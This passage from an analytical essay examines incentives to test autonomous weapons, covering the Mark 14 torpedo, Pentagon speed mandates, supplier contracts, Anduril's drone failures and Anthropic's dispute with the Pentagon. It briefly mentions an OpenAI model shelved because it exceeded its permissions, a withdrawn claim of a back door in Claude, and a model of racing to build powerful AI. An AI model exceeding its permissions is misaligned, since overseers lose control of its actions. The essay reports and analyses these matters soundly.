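Delaying a weapon for more testing can also lead to soldiers' deaths. Suppose a failure would kill five soldiers, and the second round of testing lowers the risk of failure from 4 to 2 per cent. That round saves a tenth of a life on average. If it takes a month, and one more soldier dies in that month because the unit lacks the drone, the delay causes ten times as many deaths as the testing prevents.

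In peacetime nobody dies because of the delay, so the same test saves lives and costs only money. Even if there is a 5 per cent chance that a war starts during that month, the delay causes an average of 0.05 deaths, which is still fewer than the test prevents. The right amount of testing for a given drone therefore depends on whether the army is at war, and an army under attack can sensibly accept a risk that would be careless in peacetime.

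### The torpedoes that the Navy could not afford to fire

The US Navy saved money on peacetime testing of the Mark 14 torpedo, its submarines' standard weapon, and suffered for it in the Second World War. The torpedo only followed a course the crew had set, so it was not autonomous, but the crew could not call it back after launch.

Work on the Mark 14 torpedo began in 1931 with a development budget of $143,000. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, so ten live shots would have used about 70 per cent of the budget. The Navy held no live-fire trials. It fired torpedoes with exercise heads in place of warheads, so that they would float to the surface and it could reuse them. The exercise heads were lighter than real warheads, and with a real one the torpedo ran about ten feet too deep. The instrument for checking the depth had the same misplaced pressure port as the torpedo, so it gave the same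 wrong reading.

American submarines had fired about 800 torpedoes in combat by June 1942, when an admiral in Australia ordered a test that needed little more than a fishing net. A submarine fired a torpedo through the net, and the height of the hole showed how deep it had run. Correcting the depth fault exposed a second one. The magnetic device meant to set off the warhead under a ship's keel often did so too early. When the Navy switched that device off, it found that the firing pin tended to jam on a square hit, the kind crews had trained to make. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* fired nine carefully aimed torpedoes at a ship that had already stopped, and none exploded. The Navy took 21 months of war to isolate the three defects.

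According to *H-008-3*, an official history from the Naval History and Heritage Command, the Mark 14 torpedo had become very reliable by early 1944, but it could have done far more damage sooner if there had been enough money for realistic testing and training before the war. The 800 torpedoes fired before the net test had cost roughly $8 million at the pre-war price, many times what the Navy saved by not destroying a few in trials.

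The Mark 14's fourth fault was a tendency to circle back towards the submarine that had fired it. Circling torpedoes sank two American submarines, *Tullibee* and *Tang*, but the evidence does not show that cost-cutting before the war killed their crews. The Naval History and Heritage Command knows of no American submarine sunk by a circling Mark 14, although one theory is that the fault caused the loss of another boat, *Grunion*. Nobody knows which type of torpedo sank *Tullibee* on 26 March 1944.

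The torpedo that sank *Tang* in October 1944 was a Mark 18, a newer electric model that the Navy had ordered during the war. Of the 24 torpedoes *Tang* fired on that patrol, 22 hit enemy ships and one missed, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tang (SS 306)*. The crew fired the last one "after a careful checkover". It turned in a circle and struck the hull beside the after torpedo room, according to a Navy damage report in the online library ibiblio. A few live trials might well have missed such a rare fault. The Navy already had a better safeguard in the collars that prevented circular runs, which it had fitted to its destroyers' Mark 15 torpedoes but never to the Mark 14.

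The Mark 14's other three faults are therefore the better evidence about testing, and they are a problem for the self-interest argument. Few buyers have had a stronger interest in a working weapon than the Navy, yet it skipped the tests because it gave too little weight to its own later losses. An externality does not explain the mistake, since most of the harm fell on the Navy itself, in failed attacks and in submarine crews put at risk for nothing.

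The crews did lose faith in the weapon, as the argument implies they would. But some of them secretly switched off the magnetic device and falsified their patrol reports to hide it, which made the faults harder to diagnose. Distrust of a weapon protects soldiers only if the people who can repair the weapon hear about it.

### Why officials may undercount their own side's losses

The official who decides how much an army tests a weapon will usually move to another job soon. Suppose the drone in the earlier example serves for ten years and a failure is equally likely at any time. If failures after the official leaves do not count against them, an official who leaves three years after the drone enters service would count only three-tenths of the buyer's $50 million loss, or $15 million. On that figure, the first round of testing would save only $0.6 million, half of what it costs, so the official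 would send the drone to the troops untested. An official who stayed for seven years would count $35 million and would run the first round.

In a speech on 7 November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons. He said the new executives in charge of groups of programmes would stay longer than their predecessors and face "real consequences" if the mission failed. According to Rev's transcript, *Hegseth at National War College*, he also ordered a scorecard for each group of programmes, with the time it takes to get weapons to soldiers as the main measure. Longer postings should make officials care more about accidents, but the scorecards should also make them more concerned about delay. The scorecards will probably have the larger effect, because speed can be measured every year and an accident may never happen.

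Accidents are also rare enough that officials who skip testing will usually not see the consequences. An official who fields the drone untested, at 8 per cent risk, has a 92 per cent chance of never seeing it fail. If ten programmes each took that risk, there would be about a 43 per cent chance that none of them failed. An organisation with that experience could easily conclude that testing was a waste of time, and promote the people who skipped it.

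Officials can also be too cautious. In the speech, Hegseth complained that the department was "paralyzed by impossible risk thresholds" and rewarded people for following rules. Dumbacher, Horowitz and Kahn largely agreed in *Time to Accept Risk in Defense Acquisitions*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. They wrote that tight budgets and decades of congressional investigations had produced a system that is good at preventing fraud but slow and expensive.

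Both complaints can be true of the same organisation. The pre-war Navy was so careful not to waste its $10,000 torpedoes that it did not find out whether they worked. Auditors can spot a wasted torpedo at once, but a missing test becomes apparent only if the weapon later fails.

### Aircraft with nobody on board

The self-interest argument is strongest when the people who use a machine are in danger if it fails. A pilot who thinks an aircraft is unsafe can complain and eventually refuse to fly it. A drone has no one on board to object, and losing one costs much less than losing a crewed aircraft.

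Suppose a repair to a whole fleet costs $2 million. If it prevents the loss of one crewed aircraft worth $80 million, it saves forty times its cost, even without counting the crew. If the fleet consists of drones worth $20,000 each, the repair must prevent a hundred crashes to break even. A military therefore has good reason to accept a much higher rate of loss for uncrewed aircraft than for crewed ones. Holding both to the same standard would waste money and leave it with fewer drones. Dumbacher and colleagues expect the Pentagon's faster buying methods to suit cheap, mass-produced weapons best, partly because the military will replace these weapons sooner.

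A loss rate counts only wrecked aircraft, so a drone that falls into the sea and one that dives into a friendly column each count as one loss. The rate is even less informative for a drone that carries a warhead into its target, because that drone destroys itself even when it works correctly. An office that sets its test budget by the price of the aircraft will test a cheap armed drone about as carefully as a cheap camera drone, though the armed one can do thousands of times its own price in damage to the people who launched it. It makes more sense to set the budget by the harm each aircraft could do. By that standard, a $20,000 drone with a warhead may deserve as much testing of its target recognition and recall signal as a far more expensive aircraft, and much less testing of its engine.

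### Racing a rival

A rival state gives the buyer another reason to hurry. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this pressure. They were modelling a race to create the first very powerful AI, but they noted that the model could apply to other technologies in which being first brings a large advantage.

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team values a rival's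 success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*, and the cut brings a gain of ε*se*/μ. Against that, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and it would now win with a more dangerous project. This costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

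*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and μ = 1, each takes half of the possible precautions, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams, maximum capability and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
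|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The danger falls when teams are less hostile to each other and when μ is higher, meaning that skill matters more and cutting corners brings less of an advantage. Adding teams usually increases the danger. Surprisingly, so does knowing more about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason not to slow down, while teams that know nothing have neither reason. In this model, better intelligence about an enemy's drones could lead an army to test its own less.

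Buying weapons differs from this race in three ways. The model has one prize and one winner, whereas armies field many weapons over many years, and a drone that arrives second is still useful. The model also assumes that every precaution reduces a team's chance of winning, but live trials of the Mark 14 torpedo would have made American submarines much more dangerous to the enemy while slowing the programme only a little. Finally, the model treats each team as a single decision-maker, which leaves out the individual officials who hold their posts for only three years.

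The most important objection to the model is that a weapon's failure hurts its owner first, whereas in the model a disaster hurts every team equally. A drone that attacks its own column, for example, hurts the army that launched it and helps the enemy. A reader made a version of this objection in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, arguing that developers have to make a system safe in some respects for it to work at all.

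A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Take the two bitter enemies with μ = 1 again, and suppose that each values the other's failure as highly as its own success. If the rival wins the race, a team now gets 1 − *s*, the chance that the rival's weapon fails. Winning rather than losing is therefore worth *s* − (1 − *s*), or 2*s* − 1, instead of *s*. The teams stop cutting safety when this equals μ/*n*, or one half, so *s* is 0.75. The objection is a good one, since the risk of failure falls from 50 to 25 per cent, but competition still leads both sides to accept a risk that neither would accept without a rival.

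The percentages mean little, because nobody has measured μ or *e* for drones. The model adds to the self-interest argument by showing that an army can count all its own losses correctly and still field a weapon too early, because it fears that the enemy will field one first.

### The official case for speed

American officials describe military AI as a race, mainly with China, and they have drawn the conclusion the model would predict. In the November speech, Hegseth said the department would take on more "acquisition risk" so that it could lower "operational risk". He meant accepting a greater chance that a purchase goes wrong in order to reduce the danger to troops who have to fight without the equipment.

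Hegseth made a serious case that an "85% solution" today is worth more to troops than a perfect one that is still in testing. The old procedure for approving what a weapon should do often took more than 300 days for one document, and the threat might have changed by then. He pointed to the MRAP, an armoured vehicle built to withstand mines, which an earlier defense secretary, Robert Gates, got to the troops quickly by going around the normal process.

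Dumbacher and colleagues gave two more reasons for cutting back tests. When the United States had a clear technological lead, its main risk in buying weapons was overspending, but they argued that the main risk now is falling behind, since China is quickly producing missiles, ships and drones, some of them as good as American ones or better. They also argued that the slow system has not made weapons reliable, because those it fields often have errors or need more work from the manufacturer. But they warned that cutting back tests could go too far. Skeptics quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth* similarly worried that the Pentagon would buy things that never matured as expected.

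Most of the delay that Hegseth described came from paperwork, which a programme can cut without cutting tests. If it saved 200 days on approvals and used 60 of them for two more rounds of testing, it would still deliver a safer drone 140 days early. Hegseth called testing "essential at certain stages of development" and objected to "testing for the sake of testing". But he also listed "excessive testing oversight" among the things he would remove, and nobody can tell which tests are excessive without estimating what they would find.

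The 85 per cent is ambiguous too, because a drone that meets 85 per cent of its requirements might fall slightly short on range or might lack a dependable recall signal. Hegseth said that programmes would have fixed delivery dates, goals for the cost of each weapon and "reasonable mission effectiveness standards", and that "all other attributes must remain tradable". Safety for the drone's own side is therefore tradable unless somebody counts it as part of mission effectiveness or another rule, such as Directive 3000.09, requires it.

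Hegseth went further in his strategy for military AI, which the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, issued on 9 January. "Speed wins," he wrote, and he told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which AI researchers use to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. If he meant it that way, he was accepting some unintended behaviour in exchange for speed. But the passage is about adoption rates and cycle times, so he may have meant something looser.

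On either reading, the sentence treats all systems alike, when the balance of risks should depend on the system. The strategy covers chatbots for three million staff, for whom a mistake usually does little harm and a delay is a nuisance. It also covers AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where a mistake could kill a friendly unit. Moving fast may well be the smaller risk for the chatbots. For the battle-management agents, that depends on the harm another test would prevent and on what troops would suffer while they waited.

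The strategy also changes what officials have to do. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to remove, and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law. Lopez's official news report, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, quotes him as saying that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks". The testing rules in Directive 3000.09 are department policy, not law, so in principle the board could waive them.

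Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Testers can learn in 30 days whether a new model finishes more tasks than the old one, but they may need longer to learn whether it also exceeds its permissions more often. OpenAI found this problem in the model it shelved in September.

President Trump's order of June 2026 is more balanced. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster but also requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defined robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions, which the Patriot at Dhahran failed to do. Officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing military and intelligence AI. The order also calls for a test range, if there is money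 for one.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, includes two assessments of the memo. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thought it required speed and safeguards together. Michael Horowitz saw more continuity with the previous administration than change, but doubted whether people would trust this White House to carry out the safeguards. That doubt seems justified when the same department measures its programmes monthly on how fast they deploy. When a deadline and a test conflict, officials will favour the deadline because their programmes are judged on speed.

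It is harder to judge whether the United States has to hurry because its rivals test less. In the June order, the White House asserted, without offering evidence, that competitors use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Dumbacher and colleagues worry about China's output of drones and missiles, but a country can build weapons quickly and still test them well. An army that tests less because it wrongly believes its enemy does so accepts extra accidents without any benefit.

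The pressure for speed has not eased since. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and that its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things worth more than the drones it uses up. The milestones Vincent lists cover careers in robotics, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander. None concerns how reliable the drones should be, but a one-page memo about setting up a headquarters would not normally cover that.

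## What suppliers gain and lose by testing

Officials can speed up or delay a weapon's entry into service, but the company that makes it has usually tested it many times before they see it. How carefully the company tests depends largely on who pays for the testing and what the company would lose if a fault were discovered later.

### Who pays for a test, and who pays for a failure

A young arms company usually begins with investors' money. It builds and flies a drone before any army has ordered one, so it pays for every test and crash, but it can test whenever it likes without waiting for a government range. It also owns the results, and a buyer that did not pay for a test has no automatic right to see them.

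Investors put in this money for the sake of later sales. According to Jeans, a Reuters reporter, the drone boat maker Saronic was valued at $4 billion by August 2025, when procurement records showed at least $20 million from prototype agreements. Such a company could lose far more from a fall in its valuation than from any contract it already holds. It has a strong reason to test its boats so that they work, but also to put on well-rehearsed demonstrations that make them look as if they do.

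The next stage is often a prototype contract, under which the government pays a company to build and try out a few examples. The government normally pays for the tests listed in the agreement, so a failure costs the company little at first, but the company may lose the production order. The Pentagon signs many of these contracts as "other transactions", which are exempt from much of ordinary purchasing law. It can turn them into production contracts without full competition, so the prototype trial may be the last time the company has to beat a rival. Toh and Gledhill (2025), in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, reported that awards of this kind grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024.

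Production contracts divide the costs in two main ways. Under a fixed-price contract, the company delivers the weapon for an agreed sum and keeps whatever it does not spend, so each extra test comes out of its profit. After accepting the weapon, the buyer generally pays for repairs, except for hidden defects that it can prove were there at delivery. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the company's costs and adds a fee. The company has no reason to skimp on tests, but it also has little reason to get the design right the first time, because the buyer pays for repairs too. A warranty moves that expense back to the company by requiring it to repair or replace faulty weapons.

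Suppose that one more test would cost $1 million. There is a 10 per cent chance that the drones have a fault which the test would reveal, and which would otherwise emerge in service and cost $30 million to repair across the fleet. The test saves $3 million on average, so somebody ought to run it. Whether the supplier wants to depends on the contract:

| Contract | Who pays for the test | Who pays for the repair | Supplier's average gain from testing ($ million) |
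|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, no warranty | Supplier | Buyer | −1.0 |
| Fixed price, full warranty | Supplier | Supplier | +2.0 |
| Fixed price, warranty capped at $5 million | Supplier | Supplier up to $5 million, then buyer | −0.5 |
| Cost-plus | Buyer | Buyer | 0 |
| Fixed price, no warranty, but a fault would lose a follow-on order worth $25 million in profit | Supplier | Buyer | +1.5 |

The last row shows why a supplier may test thoroughly even when its contract gives it no reason to. But the follow-on order gives the supplier a reason to test only if the fault would emerge before the buyer places that order. If there is a two in three chance that the buyer will have ordered before the fault emerges, the test costs the supplier more than it saves. Buying faster therefore weakens one of the better reasons suppliers have to be careful.

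Warranties suit autonomous weapons badly. A warranty usually covers only departures from the specification, so it would not help an army whose drone attacked a friendly column because someone had loaded an old map. A drone that dives into its target also destroys most of the evidence of a defect. If the army rewrites the drone's software every few weeks to keep up with enemy jamming, the supplier has a good argument that it is no longer responsible for the fault. Even when a soldier is killed, the supplier only has to replace the drone, and American law often protects it from lawsuits by the injured.

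### The size of the orders

The orders that these companies hope for have become very large. In the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), officials requested $53.6 billion for an initiative called Drone Dominance, which they described as a multi-year investment. People often quote this as the budget for autonomous weapons, but it covers a good deal more:

| Part of the request | $ billion |
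|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems for air, sea and land | 16.9 |
| Defence against other people's drones | 14.4 |
| Supply network for autonomous operations | 13.5 |
| Software and controls that let systems work together | 4.5 |
| Personnel, exercises and upkeep | 4.3 |

Only the software entry mentions testing in its public description, though further details are classified. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gave a slightly higher figure for the office in charge, $54.6 billion, which is about 240 times the $225.9 million it had the year before. The companies could not count on the money because, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, the request relied on Congress to provide it in a separate bill.

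The larger the order, the more a supplier stands to lose if a fault comes out before the buyer decides, or if it misses the date of that decision. A company that needs two more months of cold-weather test flights but has only six weeks until the competition will usually enter its drone without finishing them.

### Software sold as a commercial product

The Pentagon can also buy a weapon's software as a commercial product, much as it buys office software. The idea is reasonable, because if many customers already buy something in an open market, competition has set a fair price and the government does not need to inspect the seller's books.

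On most other negotiated contracts above a threshold, which was $2 million in October 2025, the supplier has to give the government its cost and pricing data, which can include labour costs and invoices from recent sales. It also has to certify that the data are accurate, complete and current, and the government can reduce the price if the supplier knowingly gave false figures. These rules do not apply to commercial products, whatever the size of the contract. Congress has also stretched the term to cover military technology that is merely "of a type" that the public uses. Toh and Gledhill's examples include software licences for the Maven Smart System, which Palantir sells to the Army for analysing drone footage and other sensor data, and underwater drones that Anduril supplies to the Navy. They noted that it is hard to see how a version that handles secrets or carries weapons could be sold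 to the public.

Their evidence is more about overcharging than accidents. Boeing, for instance, charged the Air Force $4,000 for a soap dispenser, more than 80 times the commercial price. A buyer could not learn from cost data how often a drone mistakes a friendly vehicle for a hostile one, but could learn how many hours engineers spent on testing, which is a useful clue when a supplier describes its product as thoroughly tested.

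Missing technical information is the more serious problem for safety. Toh and Gledhill wrote that technology contractors often reveal little about how they train and refine their AI, and urged the military to write access to the necessary data into its contracts. A buyer that accepts a standard commercial licence may have no right to that data. Broad commercial use can make up for this in some products, such as databases, because millions of customers find more faults than any army's testers would. But commercial customers will not find faults that appear only in military use, such as software confusing two models of tank.

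In October 2025 the Senate was considering a bill to treat everything sold by "nontraditional" defence contractors as commercial. The bill would also have created an alternative testing route that relied substantially on companies to test their own products. A buyer that used both provisions would know less about the supplier's work and depend more on the supplier's account of it.

### Boats, drones and a fire

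Several of these companies had bad test results in 2025, and the press obtained some details. The best-known case involves Anduril, which makes drones and a command program called Lattice that can direct many drones at once.

In May 2025, when the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, more than a dozen rejected their instructions and automatically idled. The motionless boats became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, although stopping is often the safest thing for a faulty machine to do. Crews towed them to shore through the night, until nine the next morning. Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces part of The Wall Street Journal's investigation. In a routine follow-up report, four sailors complained of safety and security violations and of "misguidances" by Anduril. They warned of "extreme risk to force" and possible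 deaths unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration at once. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

Anduril replied that exercises combining many companies' systems are the right place for such problems to appear. It said it had fixed the software fault before testing resumed (Chomsky, *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*).

Other companies' boats caused the more dangerous accidents. During a Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software, another hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic built one of the boats and its rival BlackSea Technologies built the other. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers reached the captain, who declined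 medical help. Jeans reported that both companies and the Navy declined to comment.

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, then indefinitely paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, a supplier of control software for some of the boats. Nobody has publicly explained the pause. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

Anduril's aircraft have also crashed. In November 2025 an Altius, a winged drone that can carry munitions, fell 8,000 feet to the ground after a military plane released it over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test soon after. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* also describes a video from an Army exercise in Germany the previous January, in which a Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter, spun out of control and crashed near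 soldiers. Anduril said it had found and fixed a rotor problem. It called the failures "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but did not say how those flights had gone.

In August 2025 an Anvil, an Anduril drone designed to bring down other drones, crashed in a test in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* and other summaries of the Journal's article. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, dismissed the complaint, saying that the fire had covered 0.0002 per cent of the test site and that the Marine base at Camp Pendleton has more than 200 fires a year with mature weapons, according to a talk-show summary, TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025). The percentage would make the site 11 million acres, about a sixth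 of Oregon, so it is either a mistake or a measure of something other than land, such as the range's airspace. The comparison with Camp Pendleton is fairer, since live weapons do start fires. But the reason for the crash matters more to the soldiers who will use the Anvil than the size of the fire.

### Failing a test and misleading a customer

Anduril's general defence was that "we do fail … a lot" because it runs thousands of tests a year, with more than 200 engineers at six sites. Hart made the same case more bluntly in *Yes Blowing Shit Up Is How We Build*, arguing that an explosion is better on a test range than on a battlefield. Hart has an interest in the subject, having co-written a book with Palantir's chief technology officer, but the point is right. The pre-war Navy had no embarrassing torpedo trials because it held no trials. A company with no failures to report may have tested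 too gently, and newspapers that treat every crash as a scandal give companies a reason to test that way.

The argument works only if somebody learns from the failure before the weapon reaches the troops. On the day of the Altius demonstration, the Pentagon announced a further purchase of the drones for up to $50 million. The crashes can hardly have affected this purchase, because officials must have negotiated it earlier. This is less alarming given that the contract partly covered testing.

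The number of successful tests also matters. An army might accept two crashes in 200 flights from a cheap drone, but it would worry about 40. Reuters could not find out how many Altius flights had failed, and the number of hours flown does not show this. It is also unclear whether every failure involved a product that Anduril was already selling as ready. The company had called the Altius battle-ready, and it might have been ready for launch from the ground while engineers were still learning to drop it from an aircraft.

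Misinforming a customer is worse than a technical failure, because it can endanger troops even when the equipment works. The sailors' word "misguidances" suggests that Anduril's staff gave the Navy wrong information or advice. This accusation is unproven. The published excerpt does not specify what the staff told the crews, and they may have been mistaken in good faith. In the parts of Anduril's reply that Chomsky quoted, the company addressed the software fault but not this accusation.

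Buyers influence how honest their suppliers are. Suppose a supplier discovers a fault and stands to make $10 million from the next order. If the buyer cancels the order whenever a supplier admits a fault, admitting it costs the supplier $10 million. Hiding it costs only $3 million on average if the buyer has a 30 per cent chance of discovering the fault itself and cancelling. If the buyer instead lets an honest supplier repair the fault for $1 million, and cancels only when it discovers that a supplier hid one, admitting the fault becomes cheaper than hiding it. This requires the buyer to have some way of finding faults itself, because a supplier with no chance of being caught would lose nothing by hiding them.

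### The companies that sell only a part

Anduril at least watches its drones fly. A component supplier may never learn that its product went into a weapon at all.

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. The drone carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times article, reported that Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and a forensic team believed operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and that it then picked its exact target, probably the propane tanks, without further help. That would make it an autonomous weapon system. An analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies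 told Kramer that the attack would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

The evidence is good but comes almost entirely from one side in the war. Meduza's summary of the article, *NYT* (2026), lists the main points. The drones had no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the half-dozen or so in the group was transmitting. This rules out a pilot steering by radio, but the drones could still have been flying to fixed coordinates. The stronger evidence comes from the drone's computer, which the Russians had not encrypted. Ukrainian officials said they found terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of target the drone could recognise. The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article does not show the one that killed the three people.

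Nvidia identified the computer from the reporters' photographs as a Jetson Orin, which it described as a consumer product for students, developers and startups. It said that it does not sell the computer in Russia but that resellers offer it widely. No public evidence suggests that Nvidia knew about the drone. It could not have tested how its computer would behave in one, and nobody would have sent it a failure report. The drone killed people when it hit a wall on its way to the petrol station, which its makers probably did not intend. Nvidia cannot find out whether its computer contributed to the crash.

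The same ignorance could endanger the operators of a friendly army's drone. If an integrator buys its computers from a reseller and Nvidia later discovers that a batch fails in the cold, Nvidia will not know whom to warn. It would help if integrators bought directly from the chip maker and told it enough to receive its warnings. This would help more than extra testing by the chip maker, which cannot test for a use it does not know about. Some integrators will not want to share this information, because a supplier that knows what they are building could refuse to sell to them.

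Even when every supplier knows it is working on a weapon, faults can arise in how their products work together. A person with direct knowledge of the Navy's boat accidents told Jeans that the accidents came from a mixture of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external control software. The maker of the boat and the maker of the software could each test its own product thoroughly and still miss a fault that only a test of the complete boat would reveal. Neither company has much reason to pay for that test on its own.

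A model maker may know who its customer is but not what the customer does with the model. Anthropic had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, but it could not directly see how the military used Claude. The version for national security work recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores. Its engineers could study the model's failures in their own tests, but they could learn about failures in the field only if the military told them.

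### What rewards a careful supplier

Suppliers lose business when their weapons disappoint their users. Soldiers of Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. Anduril's early Ghost drones also struggled against Russian jamming. The company kept engineers in Ukraine at its own expense, redesigned the Ghost and delivered the new model to the front in December 2023. Its contracts did not require this, but it wanted to sell drones to other armies watching the war, and a reputation for failing in Ukraine would have hurt those sales.

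A supplier's reputation depends on the next buyer hearing how its weapons performed, however, and armies keep much of that secret. Ukraine treats the performance of weapons as restricted information. Taiwan received 131 Anduril drones in 2025 and would not discuss how well they worked. In March 2025 Britain announced a £30 million contract to send Anduril's Altius drones to Ukraine, a year after Ukraine's security service had reportedly stopped using them. The new drones were for use over the Black Sea, and British officials told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with them. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anduril had improved the drone, whether it suited the navy's work better or whether one of the two reports was wrong.

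When ordinary soldiers compare rival products in trials, the buyer gets information that no salesperson controls. Soldiers notice things that engineers miss, and they have a strong reason to complain about a machine that might hurt them. The US Army's 10th Mountain Division praised the Ghost X drone in several climates but reported that it needed better power management in extreme cold. A supplier that knows troops will compare its drone with a competitor's in the snow has a good reason to test it there first.

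The buyer still has to act on what the soldiers report. In 2018 the Army made an agreement with Microsoft, worth up to $22 billion, to develop augmented-reality headsets. Four years later, an inspector general found that the programme had not defined a minimum level of user acceptance. A member of Congress revealed that most of the soldiers who tried the headset had reported at least one physical impairment. Toh and Gledhill recounted that by October 2025 the Army had spent seven years and $1.5 billion without choosing an effective prototype, and that Anduril was taking over the contract. The soldiers' complaints may have kept a bad product out of service, but the process was slow and expensive.

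Competitive trials also reward suppliers only for what the judges score, so a drone's ability to spare friendly vehicles helps it win only if the judges put friendly vehicles on the range.

### A supplier that refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a test case for what happens when a supplier refuses a use of its product because of what it knows about the product. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

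Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, on terms that always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while those limits were in force. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new term that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in emails that Claude's training and testing did not support such uses, and that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous warfare. He said Anthropic's proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic also had an objection that did not depend on test results, saying that dropping the limits would contradict its values.

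Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and called the concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until five o'clock on 27 February to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

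The government's main reasons came from a memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael cited the refusal, Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", and an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. He took the questions as a sign that the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the department had misunderstood the episode. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued for the government that a vendor which keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. This is a real safety concern, because soldiers who rely on a system can die if it refuses an order in battle.

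Anthropic's limits could not have had that effect directly, because they existed only in the contract and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. The government first claimed that Anthropic had a back door into the deployed model, but by August had retreated from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising its views, and set aside the designation under one purchasing law.

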